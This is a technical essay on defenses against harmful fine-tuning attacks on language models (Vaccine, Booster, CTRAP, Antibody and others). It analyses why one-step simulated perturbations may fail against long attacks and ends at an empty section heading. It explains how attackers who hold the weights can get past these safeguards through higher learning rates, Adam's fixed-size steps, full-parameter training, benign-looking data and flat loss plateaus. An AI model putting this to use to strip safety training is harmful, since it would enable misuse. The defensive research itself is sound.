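# One-step weight perturbations as stand-ins for multi-step harmful fine-tuning attacks

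## Harmful fine-tuning and the defenses that simulate it

Large language models learn most of their abilities in pretraining, when a developer trains them to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Because the corpus contains harmful material, developers then add safety training, also called safety alignment. They train the model further, typically on harmful requests paired with refusals, until it declines such requests. Safety training is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training on a comparatively small dataset. A harmful fine-tuning attack is fine-tuning that makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests.

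A harmful fine-tuning attack can succeed with only ten pairs of a malicious prompt and a compliant answer, according to earlier work cited in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakens safety training, though less.

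Researchers have proposed a series of defenses against harmful fine-tuning, and *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen of them by mechanism. In many defenses, the developer simulates a future attack while training the model and adjusts the model so that the simulated attack does little damage. To save computation, the simulated attack often consists of one small step, while a real attacker takes hundreds or thousands.

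### Steps, losses and scores

A model's behavior depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that together form one long vector w. Training lowers a loss L(w), which is high when the model predicts the desired answers badly. For language models the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a desired answer, averaged over the dataset. The gradient ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a gradient step moves the weights the opposite way:

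wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

The learning rate η sets how far each step goes. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates, and the formula above is the simplest one, plain gradient descent. Most people who fine-tune language models instead use Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Each weight therefore moves by roughly η per step, whether its gradients are large or small.

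Each step normally uses a small batch of examples, and one full pass through the dataset is an epoch. An attack's length is its number of optimizer steps, which depends on the dataset size, batch size and number of epochs. For example, Zloczower and colleagues fine-tuned on 9,000 harmful examples in batches of eight for three epochs, or 3,375 steps.

An attacker also chooses which weights to train. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a LoRA update of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training therefore takes less memory and compute, but the change to the matrix can have rank at most 8.

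Two losses measure how an attack affects safety. The harmful loss, h(w), is the model's average prediction loss on harmful answers to harmful requests, so a lower value means the model fits those answers better. The alignment loss, f(w), is its average prediction loss on refusals or other safe answers to such requests. An attack can lower h, raise f, or do both.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) show both movements in Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, in their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. They gave the model safety training and then fine-tuned it on SST2, a dataset of sentences labeled by sentiment, with varying shares of harmful examples mixed in. Alignment loss was higher after fine-tuning with larger harmful shares, which means the model was losing its refusals. When they fine-tuned on harmful data alone, the harmful loss fell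 with more steps. It also fell on harmful examples outside the training set, so the model was not just memorizing the attacker's answers. Accuracy on the sentiment task barely changed with the harmful share, so a provider who checked only the customer's task would not have noticed the damage.

How the model answers matters most in the end. The harmful score, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of test requests that get a harmful answer, as judged by a classifier or another language model. Papers compute it in different ways, so their scores are hard to compare directly. The survey lists papers that count the answers a moderation model flags, papers that have GPT-4 grade each answer on a five-point scale, and one that only matches strings. Zloczower and colleagues average a judge's grades between 0 and 1. The score also has no gradient, because it is computed from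 judgments of generated text, so a defender who wants to train against an attack has to use one of the losses.

### Why the defender has to guess

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can filter the customer's data, mix refusals into it, or repair the model afterwards. In a test that the survey reports, though, a moderation model let 7.71% of harmful examples through. Filtering also misses data that is not overtly harmful but still shifts the model away from its safe behavior, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026) points out. Work done during or after fine-tuning adds to the cost of every customer's job.

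A developer applies an alignment-stage defense before releasing the model or handing it over for fine-tuning, and has no control afterwards. The developer applies it only once, and it is the only one of these options left when the weights are published. The drawback is that the developer does not know what data the model will be fine-tuned on. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) stress that the provider does not have the customer's data until a fine-tuning request arrives, and they set out to design *Vaccine*, one of the early defenses of this type, without assuming any knowledge of that data.

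*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* formulates the problem in terms of A(w), the weights an attacker ends up with after starting from w. The defender wants w itself to be useful and A(w) to have a low attack success rate. But A is an entire training run whose data, length and learning rate the attacker will choose later, so the defender can only substitute a guess for it.

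Even if the defender guessed the attack correctly, simulating it would take a lot of computation, because the defender's own training takes many steps and the attack has to start afresh from the current weights at each of them. Simulating a 1,000-step attack at each of 1,000 defensive steps takes a million gradient computations. A one-step perturbation, which is a simulated attack made of a single gradient step (usually rescaled to a fixed length), reduces this to a thousand, which is why the method is popular.

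### Two kinds of attacker

How bad the guess can be depends on who controls the training run. In their survey, Huang and colleagues assume that a provider offers fine-tuning as a service and that customers upload data, some of it harmful, whether on purpose or through carelessness. The provider picks the algorithm, the learning rate and the number of epochs, and can do so with safety in mind. For example, Huang and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.00001 for their own experiments, partly because the model could learn the customer's task at that rate without its harmful score rising much.

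Real services have not kept strictly to this division of labor. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* explains how customers can set the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier. OpenAI is now closing that service, and according to its *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Thinking Machines, an AI company, sells an intermediate service called Tinker, in which the customer writes the loss function and training loop for an open-weight model and the company supplies the machines. Because Tinker uses LoRA to share computing power between customers, an attacker would control the training steps but not which weights they change.

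In the open-weight setting, the attacker downloads the weights and controls every part of the fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues list the data, the objective, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. The defender acts once, before release, and the attacker acts afterwards with access to the defended model. The attacker's one constraint is that the resulting model must still be useful. An attack fails if the model complies with every request but can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

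Attackers are also limited by how much training they can pay for. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines the attacker by a budget of training steps and distinguishes two standards for a defense. A defense has strong resistance if harmfulness stays below a threshold set by the defender however long the attacker trains, and weak resistance if crossing that threshold takes more steps than the budget allows. Even weak resistance is a claim about many steps, so a defender who simulates one step needs some reason to think the result holds over many.

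When a provider controls fine-tuning, a one-step perturbation could in theory cover the distance that a multi-step attack moves the weights. If training uses plain gradient descent for T steps with learning rate η, and no gradient along the way has norm greater than G, the weights end up at most ηTG from where they started. A provider who keeps η and T small therefore keeps the fine-tuned model close to the released one, possibly within the distance that the simulated step covered. This argument fails against an attacker who holds the weights, because the attacker can raise η or T to go beyond whatever distance the defender prepared for.

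### Where the single step comes from

The one-step perturbation was not invented for this purpose. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, wanted models that do better on data they have not seen. Earlier work had linked this ability, generalization, to flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for such regions by minimizing the loss at the worst point within a small radius ρ of the current weights:

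min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

Here ε is a perturbation, a vector added to the weights, and ‖ε‖ is its length. (The full objective also penalizes large weights.) Finding the true worst point would require an optimization of its own at every training step, so Foret and colleagues approximate. For small ε, the loss L(w + ε) is close to L(w) plus the inner product of ε with ∇L(w). That expression is largest when ε points along the gradient and uses up the whole radius:

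ε̂ = ρ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

SAM moves to w + ε̂, computes the gradient there, returns to w and takes an ordinary training step with that gradient. Each update requires two gradient computations instead of one.

The shortcut works well for its original purpose. On the image-recognition benchmark CIFAR-10, SAM cut one standard network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%. Nobody is going to move that network's weights after training. SAM uses the worst-case perturbation only to find flat regions, so if the single step misses the true worst point, the network loses at most some accuracy. Foret and colleagues could choose the perturbation distance ρ like any other training setting, by trying six values between 0.01 and 0.5 and keeping the one that did best on held-out data. A defender can't set the relevant distance this way, because the attacker decides how far to move the weights.

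Defenses against harmful fine-tuning took over the form of the calculation. In Vaccine the perturbation applies to the model's internal activations, and Huang, Hu and Liu note the likeness to SAM themselves. Others perturb the weights, as in the recent version by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. SAM steps uphill on the training loss. Nguyen and colleagues step downhill on the harmful loss, as an attacker would, and the same approximation gives the effect of the step:

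h(w − ρ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ≈ h(w) − ρ‖∇h(w)‖

One small simulated step lowers the harmful loss h(w) by close to ρ times the length of the harmful gradient at the released weights. A defender who makes this drop small has therefore made the gradient small at that point. As long as the approximation holds, this also protects against any other step of length ρ, because none could lower h(w) by more.

### What one step would have to predict

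The question is whether low damage after one simulated step predicts low damage after a real attack. Suppose a one-step perturbation barely harms a model, as measured by the harmful loss or the alignment loss, and an attacker then fine-tunes the model with their own data and settings. The prediction holds if the model's harmful score is still low at the end, or if it stays low for at least as long as the attacker has the resources to train.

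A one-step perturbation can differ from a harmful fine-tuning attack because the attack takes many steps. After the first step, the attacker computes each gradient at a new point. A calculation made at the released weights may not describe any of these later gradients, because a loss can be nearly flat at one point and steep a short distance away.

The size of an attacker's steps matters separately from the number of steps, although the two trade off. The simulated step has a fixed length ρ. Steps of plain gradient descent shrink along with the gradient, so a defense that flattens the harmful loss slows an attacker who uses it. Adam's steps shrink much less, and the attacker can also raise the learning rate. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends that evaluators test learning rates ranging from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin it.

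Fine-tuning attacks also differ in which parameters they train. Defenders often build and test their methods with LoRA, which trains only a set of added matrices, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* argues that existing alignment-stage defenses are mainly designed for such restricted updates. A simulated attack that perturbs only the added matrices does not cover the other weight changes that full-parameter fine-tuning can make.

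Of the differences between the simulated step and a real attack, the defender has the least control over the data. The defender computes h(w) on their own harmful dataset, while the attacker uses other examples, perhaps about other kinds of harm. The mismatch is greater when the attacker's data looks harmless, because the attacker is then not following the harmful gradient at all. Training on such data can weaken the model's refusals, which raises the alignment loss, and a simulated step that lowers the harmful loss imitates this effect poorly.

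## How one-step defenses model the attacker

Some defenses simulate the attacker with a step that lowers the harmful loss. Others take a step that raises the alignment loss, to find the small weight change that would most damage the model's refusals, whatever might cause it. Zloczower and colleagues separate the two approaches in their survey. They place Vaccine, its successor Targeted Vaccine and a form of unlearning based on SAM among the defenses that train against a bounded worst-case perturbation, and Booster, CTRAP and Antibody among those that train against a simulated attack. All six can work with a single gradient step per simulation.

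### Worst-case changes to activations

Vaccine perturbs a model's activations instead of its weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. Huang and colleagues ran the same refusal examples through a model before and after fine-tuning and compared the outputs of its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. The more harmful data the fine-tuning set contained, the further these outputs had moved. Huang and colleagues call this harmful embedding drift, and it led them to perturb activations. They conjecture that the drift causes the loss of refusals, though their measurements only show the two increasing together.

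A little algebra connects the drift to the attacker. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW. The output then changes from Wx to Wx + ΔWx. A defender who does not know ΔW can add a vector ε to the output instead, and train the model to refuse anyway. Vaccine does this with the worst ε of limited length:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of f(w; ε) ]

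Here f(w; ε) is the alignment loss when the model runs with ε added to its layer outputs, and ε collects the perturbations of all the layers. The solution uses the same linear approximation as SAM. For layer l it is

ε_l = ρ∇_l f / ‖∇f‖

where ∇_l f is the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to that layer's output, and ‖∇f‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients joined into one vector. The whole model therefore shares one budget ρ, and the layers that affect the alignment loss most get the largest shares.

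Each Vaccine update takes two passes through the model. The first computes ε on a batch of harmful requests paired with safe answers. The second runs the same batch with ε added to the activations and computes the gradient used to update the weights. If the training works, the model still gives its safe answers when its activations are shifted by ρ in the worst direction. Vaccine uses no harmful answers, so it does not depend on guessing what the attacker will teach the model to write.

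However, ε is only a loose substitute for ΔWx. An attacker's ΔW shifts the activations for every input at once, while Vaccine can pick any ε within radius ρ, including shifts that no fine-tuning run would produce. The drift in a real attack also isn't limited to ρ. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which later used Vaccine as a comparison, set ρ = 5 after trying five values between 0.1 and 10, so the radius was chosen by tuning the defense rather than by measuring how far an attack moves the activations.

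*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) perturbs only some layers. In a 32-layer model, perturbing roughly the first 20 layers protected better than perturbing all of them. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful data, which suggested choosing layers by gradient size instead of trying every combination. At regular intervals, the method measures s_l, the length of the harmful loss gradient with respect to each layer's output. For every update, it draws a few layers at random, with probabilities proportional to s_l, and freezes the others. It then runs Vaccine's two passes, dividing the budget ρ among the drawn layers only.

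Harmful answers therefore influence which layers are perturbed, but the alignment loss still determines the perturbation's direction. Targeted Vaccine models the attacker the same way as Vaccine but selects layers better and needs less memory. Liu and colleagues could run it for a 7-billion-weight model on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

### Worst-case changes to weights

SAM-based unlearning perturbs the weights themselves. Unlearning is training that aims to remove knowledge from a model, for instance about biological weapons, and relearning is the recovery of that knowledge by fine-tuning. An unlearning method typically minimizes a forget loss ℓ_f, which is low when the model no longer reproduces the unwanted texts, plus a retain loss ℓ_r, which is low when the model still handles ordinary text. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning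 Attacks*, added an attacker who changes the weights by δ to raise the forget loss again:

min over w of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(w + δ) + λℓ_r(w) ]

This is SAM applied to the forget loss, with an added retain loss weighted by λ. The linear approximation gives δ = ρ∇ℓ_f/‖∇ℓ_f‖. The update uses the forget gradient at w + δ plus λ times the retain gradient at w. Like the usual implementation of SAM, it treats δ as constant, although δ depends on w.

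Fan and colleagues set the perturbation radius ρ to 0.01. A radius of 0.001 gave little extra protection, and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. One of the unlearning methods they tested changes only layers 5 to 7, but an attacker can train every layer, so they perturbed layers 1 to 7.

The formula describes a worst case, but the perturbation also resembles a first step of relearning, because Fan and colleagues assume that the attacker's loss is −ℓ_f. An ordinary attacker would instead minimize the prediction loss on the forgotten texts. How closely these two losses match depends on the choice of forget loss ℓ_f. Fan and colleagues mostly use negative preference optimization, whose loss depends on a text only through the probability that the model assigns to it, relative to the probability before unlearning. For a single text, the gradient step that raises this forget loss therefore has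 the same direction as the one that lowers the prediction loss. For a batch, the directions differ somewhat because the two losses weight the texts differently.

Zloczower and colleagues adapted the method, which was built for another purpose, to protect refusals by using harmful answers as the texts to forget. In their version, the worst-case perturbation moves the weights in nearly the direction that lowers the loss on those answers.

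### A first step of learning harmful behavior

Booster starts from the attacker's own update. Huang and colleagues compared the fall in harmful loss during harmful fine-tuning with the effect of fine-tuning on SST2 alone, which raised the harmful loss slightly and hardly changed the harmful score. They concluded that a defense should limit how much a harmful step can lower the harmful loss, and added a penalty for this to ordinary safety training:

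f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

The bracketed term is the fall in harmful loss after one simulated step of length α, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. By default, α is 0.1 and λ is 5. Meta-learning researchers had already used losses measured after a gradient step to train models that adapt well to new tasks, while Booster is meant to make harmful fine-tuning work poorly.

Each update of Booster needs three gradient evaluations:

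1. Compute ∇f(w) on a batch of harmful requests with safe answers.
2. Compute ∇h(w) on a batch of harmful requests with harmful answers.
3. Move the weights to w′ = w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖ and compute ∇h(w′) on the same harmful batch.

The algorithm then returns to w and takes an ordinary training step with

∇f(w) + λ[∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)]

In Huang and colleagues' setup, this increased safety training time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours. They train with LoRA, so w stands for the added matrices, and the simulated step does not change the original weights.

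The update is not the exact gradient of the objective. Changing w also changes the direction of the simulated step, and the chain rule accounts for this with a term that contains the second derivatives of h. Huang and colleagues leave that term out because it is expensive to compute. Write g for ∇h(w), ĝ for g/‖g‖, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of h at w. The missing term is then

λ(α/‖g‖) H(I − ĝĝᵀ)∇h(w′)

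The factor I − ĝĝᵀ removes the part of a vector along ĝ. When α is small, ∇h(w′) still points almost exactly along ĝ, so very little of it remains. To leading order, the missing term has size proportional to α²/‖g‖, while the difference that Booster keeps is proportional to α. The shortcut is therefore accurate if α times the curvature of h is small compared with ‖g‖. It can become less accurate as training succeeds, because the penalty reduces ‖g‖, which makes the missing term relatively larger unless the curvature also falls.

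Booster penalizes a fall in harmful loss, but it does not require the loss to be high. Huang and colleagues recorded the harmful loss and the alignment loss during safety training. Ordinary training raised the harmful loss to 3.92 after 10,000 steps. With Booster it rose only from 1.58 to 1.74, even though the alignment loss ended almost as low as in ordinary training. An attacker who fine-tunes the Booster model therefore starts from a lower harmful loss but reduces it more slowly.

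A model can have a low harmful loss h at release and still refuse harmful requests. The loss averages over every word of a harmful answer, given the words before it, so a model can predict the later words well and still begin its own reply with a refusal. For the same reason, a simulated step can lower h without making the model much more likely to comply.

Huang and colleagues first tried to keep the harmful loss high after the simulated step, which is closer to the approach of TAR, a defense that simulates longer attacks. The harmful loss exploded and the model repeated a single word, so they switched to penalizing how much the step lowers that loss. In slides on *Booster*, Huang (2025) drew the ideal outcome as a harmful loss that does not fall as harmful steps accumulate, and labeled it a "fantasy curve". *Booster*'s objective constrains only the first step along that curve from any given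 set of weights.

### Collapse or refusal after the same step

Other defenders kept Booster's simulated step but changed the condition the model should meet after it. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) doubted that a defender can stop a capable model from learning harmful answers. When they attacked two models that had undergone unlearning, both caught up with an undefended model within about 400 steps. So they let the attacker's training proceed but made it ruin the model.

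CTRAP measures this ruin with a collapse loss c(w). It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to one fixed token, such as "error", at every position in an ordinary conversation. The collapse loss is low when the model outputs that token whatever the context. The training objective is

f(w) + λc(w − α∇h(w))

with α and λ both 0.1. In CTRAP, f covers 5,000 ordinary conversations as well as refusals, so the released model still has to answer normally. The model should break down only after a harmful step.

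For small α, the second term is close to λ[c(w) − α∇c(w)·∇h(w)]. Since f keeps the model from collapsing at w, training has to lower this term mainly through the inner product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. When they do, a step that lowers the harmful loss also lowers the collapse loss. A longer harmful gradient also increases the product, because CTRAP does not rescale the step to a fixed length. In this respect, CTRAP can work against Booster, whose penalty shortens the harmful gradient.

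Yi and colleagues count three gradient evaluations per update, which is enough only if CTRAP also ignores the second-order term. In that case, the update adds λ∇c(w′), computed at the simulated point w′, to ∇f(w). Much of this added term pushes the released model itself toward collapse, and training on the ordinary conversations in f has to counteract that push. Yi and colleagues also report that the collapse loss rises during harmful fine-tuning and interpret this as the trap activating, but by their definition the collapse loss falls as a model collapses. They may have plotted a different quantity, such as the usual prediction loss on conversations.

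Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, arrived at Booster's penalty from another direction. They wanted the released weights to lie in a flat region of the harmful loss, and defined sharpness as the largest fall available within radius ρ:

s(w) = h(w) − min over ‖v − w‖ ≤ ρ of h(v)

They approximate the minimum with one normalized gradient step, which turns s(w) into the bracket in Booster's objective. This step can therefore represent either the attacker's first update or the worst point in a small ball around the weights. The two coincide if h is nearly linear over the distance ρ. If h curves, another point in the ball may have a much lower harmful loss than the one the step reaches.

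Booster gives the penalty a constant weight λ, while Antibody recomputes the weight at every update. With the choice that Nguyen and colleagues suggest, it is

λₜ = max{0, ξ − ∇s·∇f/‖∇s‖²}

where ξ is a step size. If ordinary safety training already reduces the sharpness enough, the weight is zero. It grows when lowering the alignment loss would make the harmful loss sharper.

Antibody also requires that the model still refuse after the simulated step. At w′ = w − ρ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖, it computes the loss r(w′) on pairs of a harmful request and a generic refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request". The full objective for safety training is

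f(w) + λₜs(w) + λᵣr(w′)

where λᵣ is a constant weight. One update calls for the gradients of f and h at w, and of h and r at w′. Booster trains refusals only at the current weights and hopes that a flat harmful loss will preserve them. Antibody trains them at the simulated point directly, though it treats w′ as fixed when it computes the gradient of r.

Antibody, by Nguyen and colleagues, assumes that the provider also runs the customer's fine-tuning. For each example in a batch, the provider compares the probability of the customer's answer with that of a generic refusal, and gives the example little weight if the refusal is much more likely. Nguyen and colleagues introduced this reweighting because "even small harmful gradients can accumulate over multiple updates". It limits the effect of harmful examples only while the model keeps assigning refusals a high probability, so they added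 the refusal term to train the model to do so after a harmful step. That reason does not apply to an attacker who has the weights, who will not reweight the data and so faces only the part of Antibody that its designers considered insufficient by itself.

### Where the two models of the attacker differ

The alignment loss f and the harmful loss h measure different things, so fine-tuning can raise f without lowering h, for example if the model starts answering harmful requests with irrelevant text. It can also lower h without changing f, if the model gets better at predicting the later words of harmful answers but still refuses at the start.

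Vaccine's worst-case perturbation covers any small disturbance of the model's refusals, including one caused by data that looks harmless. But an attacker might never push the model in the worst-case direction. The perturbation that most damages refusals could also turn the output into nonsense, which is useless to someone who wants harmful help. Part of the training would then go toward resisting an attack that nobody would carry out.

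Booster's simulated step follows a direction that an attacker would plausibly take, since many attackers train on harmful answers. But the defender needs harmful answers that resemble the attacker's. In the main experiments of Huang and colleagues, the defender's 5,000 harmful examples come from the same distribution as the attacker's, with no overlap between the two sets. Even then, Booster failed with 20 or fewer harmful examples, which they attributed to a poor approximation of the harmful step.

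### Combining the perturbations

Defenders still rely on one-step perturbations. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals*, a workshop paper from November 2026, combines Vaccine and Booster in a method called VaccineBooster. Each update first computes the harmful gradient, takes Booster's simulated step, computes the harmful gradient again and restores the weights. It then computes Vaccine's activation perturbation on a batch of refusals and runs the batch again with the perturbation added. The final update is

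g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h)

where g_s is the alignment gradient under perturbed activations, and g_h and g̃_h are the harmful gradients before and after the simulated step. This takes about four forward and backward passes. Because the algorithm restores the weights before it perturbs the activations, the model never has to withstand both changes at once.

Huang and colleagues had already described such a combination in an appendix to *Booster*, so VaccineBooster is new mostly in its details. It scales the activation perturbation to length ρ in each layer separately, whereas Vaccine divides one budget among the layers. With 32 layers and the default ρ = 2, the total length is 2√32, or about 11. The default λ is 0.001, one five-thousandth of Booster's. The largest value that *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* tries is 0.1, one-fiftieth of Booster's default. Its results are therefore weak evidence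 of how Booster performs at the strength Huang and colleagues recommend.

The simulated weight step has length 0.1, as in Booster, which is short compared with the test attack in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals*. That attack trains LoRA matrices of rank 32 on three projections in each layer of Llama-2-7B, or about 25 million weights, with a learning rate of 0.00002. If Adam moves each of these weights by the full learning rate, one step has length 0.00002 × √25,000,000 = 0.1, so the simulated attack is about as long as one full-sized step of the real one. With 500 harmful examples in batches of four, the real attack would take 125 steps. These steps would not all point in the same direction, but together they could easily move the weights farther than the defender simulated.

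The table below compares the seven methods. It lists each method's reported default size where a fixed value exists, except for Vaccine, whose size is the one chosen for the comparison in *Booster*.

| Method | What moves | Direction | Size of the move | What should hold afterwards | Gradient evaluations per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Activations in all layers | Up the alignment loss | 5, shared by all layers | Safe answers remain likely | 2 |
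| Targeted Vaccine | Activations in a few drawn layers | Up the alignment loss | ρ, shared by the drawn layers | Safe answers remain likely | 2, plus an occasional one on harmful data |
| SAM-based unlearning | Weights | Up the forget loss | 0.01 | The knowledge stays forgotten | 3 |
| Booster | Weights | Down the harmful loss | 0.1 | The harmful loss has hardly fallen | 3 |
| CTRAP | Weights | Down the harmful loss | 0.1 times the gradient's length | The model breaks down on ordinary text | 3 |
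| Antibody (safety training only) | Weights | Down the harmful loss | ρ | The harmful loss has hardly fallen, and a generic refusal remains likely | 4 |
| VaccineBooster | Activations and, separately, weights | Up the alignment loss; down the harmful loss | 2 in each layer; 0.1 for the weights | Safe answers remain likely; the harmful loss has hardly fallen | 4 |

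## What theory says about one step versus many

A one-step defense shapes the loss at and near the released weights, but an attacker moves the weights through thousands of other points. Basic calculus shows when behavior at the released weights predicts the rest of the attack. Booster is the easiest defense to analyze this way because it directly penalizes the drop in harmful loss after the simulated step.

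### What Booster penalizes

As before, g is the harmful gradient, ĝ its direction and H the matrix of second derivatives of h. For a small step of length α, the fall in harmful loss is

h(w) − h(w − αĝ) = α‖g‖ − (α²/2)ĝᵀHĝ + terms in α³ and higher

The number ĝᵀHĝ is the curvature of the harmful loss along the gradient. It is positive where the slope levels off as the attacker descends, and negative where the slope gets steeper. At Booster's default α of 0.1, the curvature term is smaller than the first term unless the curvature exceeds 20 times the length of the harmful gradient, ‖g‖. The penalty is therefore roughly α‖g‖, as Zloczower and colleagues also note. Huang and colleagues mention a precedent from 2022, when Zhao and colleagues penalized gradient length to make models generalize better.

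Booster's update agrees with this reading even though it leaves out a second-derivative term. The difference it computes, ∇h(w) − ∇h(w′), is close to αHĝ, and Hĝ is exactly the gradient of ‖g‖. With the default λ of 5, Booster approximately minimizes

f(w) + 0.5‖∇h(w)‖

The attacker's learning rate, optimizer and number of steps don't appear in this expression. α matters only through the product λα, so a defender could halve α and double λ with almost the same effect. As long as the approximation holds, α is more a weight on flatness in training than an estimate of how far the attacker will go.

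A small gradient also doesn't show how much further an attacker can lower the harmful loss, because the loss is flat both at the bottom of a valley, where the attacker has little left to gain, and on a high plateau, where nearly all the gain remains.

The same expansion applies to defenses that perturb in the worst-case direction. SAM's perturbation, which has radius ρ, raises a loss f by about ρ‖∇f(w)‖. But ordinary safety training already makes this term small. It reduced the alignment loss to 0.013 in Huang and colleagues' work, and a nonnegative loss that close to zero must have a small gradient unless it curves very sharply. The damage from a perturbation then depends mostly on curvature, and the gradient need not point in the direction of greatest curvature. A single step along the gradient can therefore miss the worst perturbation even within radius ρ.

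### When a small gradient predicts a long attack

Suppose the attacker ends up at weights v, a distance D from w, and the harmful gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. Then

h(w) − h(v) ≤ ‖g‖D + (M/2)D²

Booster makes the first term small. The second term doesn't contain ‖g‖, and it exceeds the first once D is greater than 2‖g‖/M. With a gradient of length 0.1 and M = 1, for example, this happens at a distance of 0.2. If the defender makes the gradient ten times shorter without reducing M, it happens at 0.02. Shortening the gradient always improves the bound, but it also shrinks the distance over which the first term is larger.

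The direction of the curvature is just as important. If the harmful loss is convex along the line from w to v, meaning that the slope never gets steeper on the way down, then the loss stays above its tangent and

h(w) − h(v) ≤ ‖g‖D

at any distance. In that case one step does tell the defender about a long attack, provided they also know how far the attacker will move. A one-step measurement can badly underestimate the damage only if the loss gets steeper somewhere ahead.

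Whether a flat stretch of harmful loss leads to a steep drop is an empirical question. Zloczower and colleagues sketch such a drop for a typical defense, but they present it as one possible mechanism and don't measure it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a Booster model on data that was 10% harmful and recorded a slow decline in harmful loss over 2,000 steps. Their result doesn't show what a longer or stronger attack would have reached.

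Zloczower and colleagues also argue more generally that every defense they survey assumes a limited attacker, and that enough training takes the model out of the region the defense was built for. The defense's guarantee does lapse outside that region. But the harmful loss need not then fall quickly, or at all, because a network may stay flat well beyond the points where it was trained to be flat.

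For plain gradient descent, the same assumptions also limit the attacker's speed. The gradient can grow by a factor of at most 1 + ηM per step, so after T steps the attacker has moved no farther than

(‖g‖/M)[(1 + ηM)ᵀ − 1]

where the superscript T is an exponent. When T is much smaller than 1/(ηM), this is about ηT‖g‖, so the attack can't get much farther than repeating its first step T times would take it. Beyond that, the limit grows exponentially. Halving the gradient then adds only about 0.7/(ηM) steps of guaranteed delay, however short the gradient already was. The actual delay can be much longer, depending on the shape of the loss.

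### A constructed example

A made-up loss with a single weight x shows how a harmless-looking first step can precede a successful attack:

h(x) = 3 − 2/(1 + e^(5−x))

The loss h is close to 3 when x is small and close to 1 when x is large. It is steepest at x = 5, where h = 2. The attacker starts at x = 0, where h is 2.987 and the slope is only −0.013. A simulated step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.0014, which looks safe.

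Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 nevertheless reaches x = 5 in roughly 80 steps. For most of that time the attack seems to be failing. The loss is still 2.97 after 40 steps and 2.88 after 70, but it falls to about 1.13 by step 90. A defender who tested this model for 50 steps would conclude that the defense works.

A straight-line loss with the same starting value and slope as the curve falls by 0.0013 after one step of length 0.1, almost the same as the curve does. One short step therefore can't distinguish the two losses, even though by x = 5 the line has fallen by 0.07 and the curve by 0.99.

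An attacker who takes fixed steps of 0.1 needs only 50 steps to reach x = 5, because the steps don't shrink on the plateau. Adam behaves somewhat like this. The difference becomes much larger if the defender manages to flatten the loss further, for example by moving the steep part from x = 5 to x = 8:

| Position of the steepest point | Fall in loss after one step of 0.1 | Steps to reach it by gradient descent (learning rate 1) | Steps to reach it with fixed steps of 0.1 |
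|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 0.0014 | About 80 | 50 |
| x = 8 | 0.00007 | About 1,500 | 80 |

The one-step measurement improves by a factor of 20. Attack time grows almost as much under plain gradient descent, so the measurement predicts attack time well in that case. With fixed steps, the attack takes only 1.6 times as long.

Even against plain gradient descent, flatness doesn't always delay the attacker this much. Near the top of a rounded hill such as h(x) = 3 − x²/2, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies x by 1.1 at every step. Starting 20 times closer to the top makes the initial gradient 20 times smaller but delays the attacker by only about 31 steps.

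### How much of the delay Adam removes

Adam averages gradients over recent batches, so a weight moves by the full learning rate only if its gradients are consistent from batch to batch, and moves more slowly if they mostly cancel out. Flattening the harmful loss therefore slows Adam to the extent that it shrinks the average harmful gradient relative to the variation between batches. If both shrink in proportion, Adam moves as fast as before. Booster computes its penalty on single batches, so it reduces the average and the variation together, and its objective doesn't specifically lower their ratio.

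If every fine-tuning example is harmful, Adam rescales a weakened harmful gradient back up. But in Huang and colleagues' default attack, 100 of the 1,000 examples are harmful and the rest come from an ordinary task. The ordinary examples therefore largely determine the quantity that Adam divides by, and a weaker harmful gradient contributes less to each update. The theory predicts that Booster should hold up better against a customer who uploads some harmful data than against an attacker who trains only on harmful data.

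### How far a real attack moves the weights

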